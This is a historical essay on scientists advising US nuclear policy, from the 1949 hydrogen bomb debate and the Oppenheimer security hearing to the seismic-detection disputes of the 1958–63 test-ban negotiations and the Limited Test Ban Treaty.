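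The committee's members had gone home after their meeting, which Rabi later regretted, while their opponents kept lobbying. Rabi accused the scientists among these opponents of breaking the rules, but Lawrence and Teller had no official channel like the GAC, and Oppenheimer was lobbying too. The physicist Karl Compton, who headed a research board at the Defense Department, wrote to Truman that giving up the weapon without inspections in the Soviet Union would be foolish.

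McMahon challenged the committee's moral argument by asking Truman how one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. The question was awkward for scientists who had just asked for more atomic bombs. DuBridge answered that if the country's moral position was already bad, the country should improve it, not make it worse. Fermi replied more practically that commanders could use atomic bombs more selectively.

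In their formal opinion of 23 November, the Joint Chiefs said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Robert LeBaron, who handled relations between the Pentagon and the commission, had admitted a week earlier that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they would use it.

The debate was secret until 18 November, when the *Washington Post* picked up a senator's careless remark on television. Truman then forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public. The ban hurt the committee, which had wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement. Some opponents of the bomb also favoured secrecy. Hans Bethe, for one, feared that a public argument would push the Soviet Union into a race.

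Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Acheson had the deciding vote. He knew Oppenheimer well from their work on international control, but when the two men talked, he could not see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer then dropped his plan to appeal to Truman directly.

On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He announced that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a poll taken around that date, 73 percent of Americans supported him and 18 percent did not, although about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

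The next day Truman learned of Klaus Fuchs's spying. Fuchs had attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946. Oppenheimer doubted that what Fuchs learned there had helped the Soviet Union, since the early design was of so little use. On 10 March, partly because of Fuchs, Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing the bomb, although nobody yet knew how to build it.

Galison and Bernstein doubt that scientists on either side decided the matter. Physicists had told politicians that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but Truman and Acheson had their own political and diplomatic reasons for wanting it. This seems right. By late January the opponents had lost most of their support inside the government, and even Smyth was wavering. The committee certainly had access, and the commission adopted much of its advice on fissile material and fission weapons. The committee failed only in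 its attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb.

### The new design and the first tests

The programme soon ran into trouble. In 1950 Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the deuterium would probably stop burning, and estimates of the tritium required kept rising. That November Dean, now chairman of the commission, warned Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs, compared with the eight DuBridge had estimated a year earlier.

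Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed using a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel as well as ignite it, with the bomb's X-rays carrying the energy. The design removed many of the technical obstacles and looked comparatively cheap. Oppenheimer supported it at a meeting in June and later called it "technically sweet".

Oppenheimer had not quite given up on limiting the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 Acheson appointed him and Vannevar Bush to a panel on arms control, which urged the government to postpone the first full test and seek a ban on thermonuclear testing. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar, but by then the test was only months away, and the panel found no support in Washington.

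| Date | Test | Yield in tons of TNT | What the country tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 million | The new design, in a device the size of a house |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 500,000 | A very large fission bomb, as a reserve |
| August 1953 | "Joe 4" (Soviet) | A few hundred thousand | A bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion |
| March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 million | A hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
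| November 1955 | First Soviet superbomb | A few million | A design probably similar to the American one |

The committee's technical forecast held up well. The members gave better than even odds of success within five years, and Mike exploded three years later. They were somewhat lucky, since the design they knew about did not work and someone had to invent another. They were wrong to think that smaller hydrogen bombs would never compete with fission weapons. The new design made smaller bombs practical, and they later became a standard part of the arsenal.

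The committee's strategic forecasts were less accurate. The majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade, but the Soviet Union had it in six years. The commissioners were more realistic, telling Truman that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as fast as the United States. Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch during the October meeting that the Soviet Union would not build the bomb if the United States did not, but both governments started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. Whether atomic bombs alone would have deterred a Soviet Union with hydrogen bombs was never tested.

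Besides its moral objections, the committee had predicted that the weapon would damage America's reputation. Fallout from the Bravo test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and set off protests abroad. Eisenhower, by then president, worried that the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He considered a pause in testing but dropped the idea when Strauss and the military objected. The prediction was partly right, though people were protesting against the fallout as well as the weapon.

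### York's case for the committee

After the government declassified nearly all of the committee's report in 1974, Herbert York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed its advice. York was well placed to judge, having been the first director of Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, which Teller had lobbied for. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested Joe 4 in August 1953, as it did. In this scenario, the United States would have kept improving its fission weapons and would already have tested King, a fission bomb at least as powerful as Joe 4.

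Joe 4 would then have set off a crash programme in America. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's announcement to Mike, and the same interval from August 1953 would have ended in the spring of 1956. York thought the work could have gone faster, because physicists would have had better computers and the results of the booster test. He therefore put the American superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

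In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its own superbomb in November 1955. A lead of a few months would have given neither side much advantage, since building a stockpile takes far longer, and the United States had more factories. York thought it more likely that the Soviet superbomb would have come in 1957 or 1958, after the American one. Without the Mike test, Soviet scientists would have lacked its proof that a much better design existed, and any clues to that design that its fallout may have given them.

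York also described a better outcome, in which neither country developed the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could negotiate about it. He gave this "much less than an even chance" but thought the benefit would have justified a small risk.

York's worst case is the weakest part of his argument. He used the actual date of the Soviet test as the earliest possible one, but Truman could not have known that date. A Soviet team might have found the right design in 1953, and American intelligence had just failed to predict the first Soviet atomic test. York answered that the American stock of fission bombs would have been enough even then. That addresses the military danger, but Dean and the Joint Chiefs also worried about how allies and the American public would react if only the Soviet Union had the weapon.

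York makes a good case that the United States could have safely waited, at least for a few years. He does not show that waiting would have prevented an arms race, nor did he claim that it probably would. The committee's majority had hoped that American restraint would limit the arms race by example, but the early Soviet programme makes that hope look unrealistic. Fermi and Rabi's proposal is more convincing because it would have tested Soviet intentions before the United States gave anything up permanently.

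### Changes of position

Galison and Bernstein found that most of the main participants in the hydrogen bomb debate changed their minds, some of them several times. Later accounts often divide the scientists into two fixed camps, with Oppenheimer and Conant against the bomb and Teller and Lawrence for it. Galison and Bernstein blame this partly on historians' reliance on the transcript of the 1954 hearing.

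| | During the war | September 1945 | 1947 to September 1949 | October 1949 to January 1950 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviet Union also held back |
| Conant | For, with doubts | No recorded position | Uneasily for | Against |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Little interest | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For |
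| Teller | For | For | For | For |

In June 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, as the Scientific Panel, recommended research on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. By late September, weeks after Hiroshima, they opposed developing it, and Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with it.

Bethe took out a patent on the Super in 1949, but that autumn he refused to work on it after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. He campaigned against it in 1950. After the Korean War began, he agreed to consult on the project, hoping the bomb would prove impossible, and he joined fully once the new design made a race with the Soviet Union look unavoidable.

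Most of these changes of mind followed public events or new physics. The failure of international control brought several scientists back to the Super, the Soviet test divided them, and the Korean War and the new design quietened most of the opposition. These were sensible reasons to change one's mind, but the changes made the committee's advice harder to follow. The GAC had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, but six of its members now wanted the country never to build it. LeBaron could not understand why speeding up an existing programme caused such a fuss, and the committee had not explained why.

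### Whether the committee exceeded its remit

The GAC's legal remit was scientific and technical, but much of its case against the Super concerned morality, diplomacy and Soviet behaviour. The board that heard the charges against Oppenheimer in 1954 objected to this. *Time*'s *THE ATOM* quotes the board's concern that he "may have departed his role as scientific adviser" to influence decisions on which his views were not necessarily technical.

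The objection does not account for what the commission had asked. A committee cannot say whether the country would use a weapon, or what the weapon would be worth in war, without discussing policy. The members also kept their technical account separate from their recommendations and reported that the bomb would probably work, even though this weakened their case. The commissioners told Truman that they too felt obliged to go beyond cost and feasibility.

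The committee had been asked for its opinion, but its members knew no more than Acheson about how Stalin would respond to restraint, and probably less. Smyth was franker about this than the committee. He told Truman that, after eight years of thinking about such questions, he was "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field".

The committee's moral stand also made its later technical advice less credible. In the winter of 1950–51 a panel under Oppenheimer reported that the Super was unlikely to be ready within five years. Calculations at the time supported this estimate, and the panel included Alvarez and several generals who favoured the bomb. Strauss nevertheless complained that people who had opposed the weapon on moral grounds were now using scientific objections to stop it. He told Dean that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme.

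### The case against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer's opponents first tried to get him off the committee. In the spring of 1952 four chemists wrote to Truman as part of a campaign against his reappointment. One of them was Farrington Daniels, who had run the Chicago poll in 1945. Another, Kenneth Pitzer, told the FBI that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Teller told the FBI that he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal, but that he wanted him out of all military work. Air Force leaders also distrusted Oppenheimer, because he wanted tactical weapons for the defence of Europe and less reliance on their long-range bombers. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer.

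Oppenheimer kept his security clearance, so officials could still consult him on secret matters. Strauss became chairman of the commission in July 1953. The two men had disliked each other since a public hearing where Strauss opposed sending radioactive isotopes abroad and Oppenheimer ranked the isotopes' importance somewhere between electronic devices and vitamins. The Los Alamos National Laboratory traces their rivalry to that remark.

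In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former aide, accused Oppenheimer of being "more probably than not" a Soviet agent, as quoted by the publisher of *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edited transcript of the hearing. Borden based the accusation partly on Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance on 23 December, and he asked for a hearing.

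A three-member board under Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, sat from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Some of the evidence against Oppenheimer was serious. He had given money to the Communist Party until at least 1942. In 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer waited eight months before telling security officers, then gave them a false story and refused for almost four months to name Chevalier. At the hearing he admitted that he had lied. But the government had known this since 1946, when he told the FBI that the story was invented.

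The board also examined why Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb and whether he had kept obstructing it after Truman's decision. All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the bomb in 1949. But five supporters of the bomb testified for him, and Arthur Compton sent a letter on his behalf. Teller did the most damage, telling the board that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in "hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more".

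Teller also testified that the United States could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had encouraged the work in 1945. Bethe had argued in 1952 that the successful design depended on an inspiration nobody could have planned, so more money and staff would not have brought it sooner. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's critics stressed his genius while Teller described his idea as a natural result of earlier work. Nobody can prove either view, but it is hard to blame the committee for much delay after January 1950, when the main obstacle was that the existing design did not work.

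The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, wrote that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb". Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy and by then the commission's general manager, agreed with the majority.

The Atomic Energy Commission then had to decide the case. It refused to hear Oppenheimer's lawyers in person but gave them until 7 June to submit a written brief. Joseph Campbell, one of the commissioners, thought even this was too generous under the rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the chairman of Congress's joint committee on atomic energy announced that he might hold hearings if the commission cleared Oppenheimer, but not if it upheld the board.

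On 29 June the commission ruled against Oppenheimer by four votes to one. The majority (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954) cited "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and his continued association with Communists. They insisted that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb and that they had attached no importance to it.

Its own list of six examples of bad character casts some doubt on this. One example concerned the October 1949 meeting. Oppenheimer had testified that the committee was "surprisingly unanimous" and that he had not known Seaborg's view. The board then confronted him with a letter from his own files, which Seaborg had written before the meeting, saying he could not conclude that the country should not build the bomb. Leaving the letter out of his report was a real failing in a chairman, because the commission should have known that one member leaned the other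 way. But he had reported that Seaborg was absent, and a letter from one undecided member would hardly have changed the committee's advice.

Smyth, the only member of the Atomic Energy Commission to vote for Oppenheimer, stressed in his dissent that Oppenheimer had given the same account of the Chevalier affair since 1946. Oppenheimer had admitted at the hearing that he invented the earlier version, and he did so before anyone produced the recording of it. Eugene Zuckert, who voted with the majority, conceded that no single incident would have decided the case for him and that he had relied on the combination.

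### Clearance as a way of excluding advisers

Truman had already removed Oppenheimer from the GAC by not reappointing him, and officials could have stopped consulting him without this procedure. Withdrawing his clearance went further by preventing anyone in government from showing him restricted data, so he could no longer give informed advice on nuclear weapons, even to an official who wanted it.

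The commission also had to prove much less than a court would have required. The Act of 1946 required it to consider a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", so it could exclude Oppenheimer without finding that he had been disloyal or had given away a secret. Such a broad test has a legitimate purpose, since a government should not have to wait for a crime before protecting its secrets. But the test also lets officials who dislike an adviser's opinions look for other grounds to remove him.

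Opposing the hydrogen bomb did not by itself end a career in government. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil in 1949, succeeded Oppenheimer as the GAC's chairman. Oppenheimer was more vulnerable because of his past associations and his lies in 1943. But many physicists of his generation had belonged to left-wing groups in the 1930s, and they now had reason to be careful about what they recommended.

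It is hard to know how many scientists held back advice, because people seldom record doing so. The clearest effects were on relations between scientists. Much of the profession shunned Teller, who later became a leading opponent of a test ban. Lawrence had planned to testify against Oppenheimer but stayed away. He was ill, and according to Galison and Bernstein he also feared offending Oppenheimer's supporters and endangering his laboratory's funding.

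In 1963 the commission, by then chaired by Seaborg, gave Oppenheimer its Fermi Award but did not restore his clearance. He died in 1967. On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, announced that her department had vacated the 1954 decision. In the *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022), she blamed "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations".

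## Scientists as negotiators of a nuclear test ban, 1958–1963

In 1949 Fermi and Rabi had proposed a pledge against the hydrogen bomb that other countries could verify from outside by watching for tests. In 1958 the nuclear powers considered a broader ban, on all nuclear tests, and sent scientists to Geneva to work out how to police it. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call this the first time governments gave a group of scientists a specific negotiating task of their own. The UN's scientific committee had done something similar in 1946, but nobody had expected its report to lead directly to a treaty.

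### Experts first or agreement first

By the mid-1950s, fallout had made nuclear testing a public issue. The chemist Linus Pauling warned that more people would die of cancer if atmospheric tests continued, and Edward Teller replied that smoking shortened lives far more. The American and Soviet governments also wanted a small first step after ten years of fruitless disarmament talks, but they still disagreed about what should come first, as they had over the Baruch Plan. The United States wanted a working control system before it signed anything, because American officials thought a closed society could test in secret more easily than an open one. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and suspected that inspection without a treaty would help American spies.

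On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The United States was about to begin a series of its own. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a "gimmick", but his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, admitted that it was a propaganda victory. Eisenhower replied with a letter on 8 April proposing that technical experts from both sides study how to police a ban. Dulles apparently drafted the letter and thought the Soviet government very unlikely to accept.

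Khrushchev at first objected that a test ban was a political question, and that experts could contribute nothing and would only waste time studying controls until governments had agreed to one. He had a point, since a government that had not committed to a ban could treat any doubt the experts raised as a reason not to sign. Eisenhower wrote again on 28 April, calling technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Soviet officials took this to mean that the talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant that the talks would show whether a treaty was feasible.

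Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, which surprised most American officials. The State Department had sent the second letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, both of which opposed a ban, so the administration had no agreed plan in case the experts succeeded.

### The Bethe panel

Eisenhower already had an American answer to the technical question. In January 1958 his science adviser, James Killian, had offered a study by the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which was then a few months old. Hans Bethe chaired the study panel. Herbert York of the Livermore weapons laboratory was a member, and the others were military officers or government employees. All of them worked on nuclear weapons or on detecting foreign tests. The panel had no seismologist, although underground explosions were the hardest to detect. Its only link to the State Department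 was a junior observer.

In April the panel reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) The panel also judged that a ban would carry little risk and that continued testing by both countries would erode the American lead in weapons.

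Other estimates of the number of stations needed in the Soviet Union varied widely. One chemist told a Senate subcommittee that ten would be enough, while the seismologist Frank Press thought that even a hundred might miss some explosions of two kilotons or more. Much of this disagreement came from different assumptions about how small an explosion the network had to detect, and the administration never settled on a threshold.

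The panel's fifteen-page report gave equal space to weapons and detection. When Bethe presented it to the National Security Council, the members spent about forty minutes on the military balance and five on detection. Jacobson and Stein doubt that the members understood how little the scientists knew. Teller complained that the panel had ignored the ways a country might hide its tests.

### The Conference of Experts

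The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The United States, Britain, France and Canada formed one panel, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania formed the other.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles told the three American experts in June that their mission was purely technical and that Washington would decide whether any particular system was good enough. He added that the system did not have to be perfect if it made cheating too risky. A draft agenda attached to the memorandum included the question of whether a country could make a 50-kiloton underground test look like one of 10 kilotons, or even 1, so the Americans had evasion in mind before they left.

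Officials had nonetheless considered politics when they chose the delegation. Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher was mildly in favour, and the chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had a reputation for neutrality. Lewis Strauss had first suggested Teller, but withdrew him after others objected. Officials would not have needed to balance the delegation's views if its work had involved only physics. Lawrence fell ill during the conference and died shortly afterwards.

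The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov chaired the Soviet delegation. Beside him was a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who said nothing in the formal sessions but clearly helped decide the Soviet position. The American delegation had only three junior State Department advisers.

The two panels agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal explosions in the air and the oceans. The one political difficulty was whether aircraft should collect debris. The Soviet scientists insisted for weeks that ground stations were enough, then accepted flights over national territory as long as the country below supplied the aircraft and foreigners flew only as observers.

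Underground explosions were much harder to identify. If no debris escapes, only seismic waves reveal the test, and earthquakes make those too. The experts relied on the fastest kind, called P-waves, which travel through the earth's interior much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. One clear downward first movement therefore proves the event was an earthquake. But if every station records an upward one, or noise hides it, the event might be a bomb, and someone may have to visit the site.

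The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier that the United States had set off under the Nevada desert in September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that nobody had detected it more than 250 miles away, then corrected the distance to about 2,300 miles because a station in Alaska had recorded it. Richards and Zavales point out, however, that the Alaskan record for that day contains many other signals of about the same size, so an observer who did not know when to look might have missed the explosion.

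### Three networks

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up sound waves from explosions in the air, with existing seismic stations helping to detect underground ones. Western scientists would not rely on stations run by a country that might cheat, because switching a few wires in a seismograph could make an upward movement look like a downward one.

The American physicists Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then calculated that a stricter standard would require about 650 posts. They wanted five stations to record a clear first movement from any event as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. Fedorov made clear that his government would never accept so many posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise designed around five kilotons.

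| Proposal | Control posts | Estimated performance underground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet | 100–110 | Identifies 5 percent of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50 percent at 5 kilotons and 90 percent at 20 (Western estimate) |
| American calculation | About 650 | Identifies 90 percent at 1 kiloton |
| British compromise | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Recognises 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton one |

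Even with the British network, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would have been indistinguishable from explosions of five kilotons or more. The conference agreed that the international control organisation could send inspectors to the sites of such events, but did not agree on how it would decide when to send them. The West wanted every unidentified event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

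Herbert Scoville, who had served on the Bethe panel and advised the American delegation in Geneva, was encouraged by the talks. His *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* lists three major Soviet concessions: the sampling flights, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil with thirty or more staff each, and inspection in principle. He also noticed that the Soviet scientists kept pressing for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, which would have been odd if their government planned to cheat. This is good evidence about Soviet intentions in 1958, but only about those of the people he met.

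The Western scientists had meanwhile made a political decision. In treating a network built around five kilotons as good enough, they assumed that secret tests of one or two kilotons would not matter much, a judgment they could not make from physics. Fisk asked Washington whether the British network posed an acceptable risk and got no answer. He also suggested leaving the choice to governments by listing all three networks in the report with their strengths and weaknesses, but Fedorov would only sign a report that recommended one. The Western delegation gave way, and the number of posts in the British compromise became the basis for the next three years of negotiation.

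The experts announced that an effective control system was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Most newspaper readers probably noticed only that it was feasible. The next day Eisenhower proposed that talks on a treaty begin on 31 October, and offered to stop testing for a year. All three nuclear powers tested as much as they could in the weeks before the talks.

### New data and the big hole

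One of those last American series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, gave signals clear enough to assess the proposed network, and the results were discouraging. Seismologists now thought that the stations nearest to Rainier had given unusually high readings, and they lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale of ground motion, and earthquakes are roughly ten times as common with each unit down the scale, so a weaker bomb signal could be confused with more earthquakes. The first movement was also harder to read than the experts had assumed, because it had to be three times as strong as the background noise rather than twice.

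On 5 January 1959, American diplomats told the Soviet delegation that they estimated the agreed network could reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not 5, and would leave at least ten times as many unexplained events as previously estimated. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, soon told the Senate that there might be 700 to 3,000 such events a year instead of 20 to 100.

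These conclusions rested on three explosions instead of one, all in the same volcanic rock at the same site. The correction to Rainier's magnitude was 0.19, smaller than the 0.4 margin of error. The scientists who first briefed Western diplomats on the data did not think the change very significant. PSAC endorsed it anyway, and some of its members later felt they had been hasty. Some officials feared that presenting the data would look like bad faith, but Eisenhower thought the government had to tell the other side what its scientists had found.

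Teller, who now directed Livermore, had meanwhile asked scientists there and at RAND to think of ways to cheat on a ban. The best idea came from Albert Latter, Richard's brother and Teller's co-author on a book opposing a ban. An explosion in a tight hole crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock flexes and springs back, and the waves are far weaker. Physicists call this decoupling. Latter calculated that it could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would look like one kiloton.

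At Geneva, Bethe had considered explosions in cavities and concluded that they would not work. When Latter presented his theory to PSAC in January 1959, Bethe accepted it at once. A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner was less alarmed. It estimated in March that a cheat could probably reduce the apparent size of an explosion about tenfold. It also described ways to restore the network's performance, such as putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10. The panel thought that unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events.

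The government kept decoupling secret for most of 1959, partly to avoid suggesting the idea to the Soviet Union. The secrecy distorted the public debate. People who were mainly worried about decoupling had to argue about the Hardtack data instead, and supporters of a ban did not know about the objection and so could not answer it.

### Technical Working Group 2

Soviet diplomats refused for most of the year to discuss the new data. In November they agreed to another meeting of scientists, Technical Working Group 2, which lasted from 25 November to 18 December 1959. Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations. The Americans wanted to revise the 1958 estimates, but Fedorov treated the 1958 report almost as a legal text because it was the technical basis for the treaty his government wanted.

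The delegations first argued about instruments. The Americans had recorded the Hardtack explosions with a seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff of the California Institute of Technology. Soviet scientists objected that it did not match the one specified in the 1958 report, and that the new data were therefore irrelevant. In the second week the delegations discovered that the English and Russian versions of the report differed, and that each described instruments similar to its own side's. The Americans quickly built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the report and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack. When a small earthquake occurred within eight hours, the instrument built to the Soviet reading recorded the first movement much less clearly, but the Soviet scientists did not change their position.

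They also disputed which readings to count. A layer deep in the earth bends seismic waves away from the surface, leaving a "shadow zone" of weak signals between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko left out readings from this zone and from two Californian stations whose readings seemed far too low. The Americans kept all of them. The Soviet average for Blanca was therefore magnitude 5.1 and the American average 4.8. The American statistician John Tukey told the meeting that almost any other statistician would find Riznichenko's procedure peculiar. But the shadow zone is real, and including its readings did lower the average, so the Soviet objection to them was better than the one about the seismographs.

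Each side then used its data to fit a formula relating an explosion's magnitude, M, to its yield in kilotons, Y. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y, with logarithms to base 10. For a five-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 4.35 and the Soviet one gives 4.67.

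| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The formulas nearly agree about large explosions and differ most about small ones, which are the hardest to find among earthquakes. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The American scientists now raised this estimate to 25,000, while the Soviet scientists lowered it to 7,400 and finally to 3,000.

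The formulas explain part of the gap. If each one-unit drop in magnitude brings ten times as many earthquakes, a drop of 0.55 brings about 3.5 times as many (10^0.55). Dividing 25,000 by 3.5 gives roughly 7,100, close to the first Soviet figure. The figure of 3,000 requires some further disagreement, perhaps the one over magnitude scales. Seismologists at the time used three scales that did not quite match, and Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had picked the one that suited them.

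The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of the American delegation, later told Congress that the issue had probably received too much attention. Seismologists had good counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. The uncertainty in extending those counts to the Soviet Union was larger than the change the new data had made.

Bethe and Latter presented the theory of decoupling in the second week. Bethe wanted a test ban, but he had to tell the meeting that his calculations of the year before were "not correct". He later wrote that he felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on an enormous scale. One Soviet scientist answered that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another that it might strengthen the signal. Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet delegation eventually accepted the theory but doubted that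 anyone could put it into practice. British scientists had set off small charges of TNT in cavities that summer, and their results tended to support Latter.

Bethe's conduct shows that a scientist can argue honestly against the policy he prefers, but decoupling helped the American case, so it is not evidence that the scientists had escaped their national positions. In the records of the meeting, Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to stress disagreement. The data were so uncertain that both groups could defend their readings in good faith.

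The delegations agreed on little beyond some improvements to equipment, and each wrote its own report. Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity, and Eisenhower publicly blamed "politically guided Soviet experts".

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

Diplomats then tried to work around the disagreement. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the air and the oceans, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. It wanted about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, provided that both sides also suspended smaller tests, but it set no number for inspections. This was probably the closest the two governments came to a treaty covering underground tests. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

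The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, after nearly three years without a test. Bethe, who reviewed the results for the government, concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the pause. In January 1962 he said publicly that a test ban was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue", but he welcomed the 1963 treaty.

New data both helped and hurt the case for a ban. Gnome, an American explosion in salt in December 1961, produced stronger signals than the larger Logan explosion. But seismologists who tried to locate it from those signals put it about 130 kilometres deep, when it was only a few hundred metres down. Under the inspection rules Soviet diplomats had proposed, it would have passed as an earthquake. Better records also lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40, so the United States could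 ask for fewer inspections.

By early 1963 Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev offered two or three. The difference probably did not matter much for detecting violations. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off still needed more than two months to find radioactive material. American studies in 1959 had concluded that inspectors would have a small chance of finding any. The two governments also discussed sealed automatic seismic stations, which American and Soviet scientists had suggested at one of the unofficial Pugwash conferences, but could not agree on how many to install.

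The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for some agreement. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans, who had brought one seismologist, Frank Press, tried a last time for a full ban, but their hosts told them that all the Soviet seismologists were away. The delegations finished the text in ten days.

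The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. A country may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The treaty provides for no control posts, inspectors or international commission, so each country watches the others with its own instruments.

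The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. Teller told senators that ratifying it would give away the country's future safety. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. France and China refused to sign, and China conducted the last atmospheric test in 1980.

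The treaty worked well against fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

### What later monitoring found

The many underground explosions gave seismologists the data they had lacked. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though the Geneva network was never built. That network could have detected explosions with signals about a tenth as strong as Americans then thought necessary.

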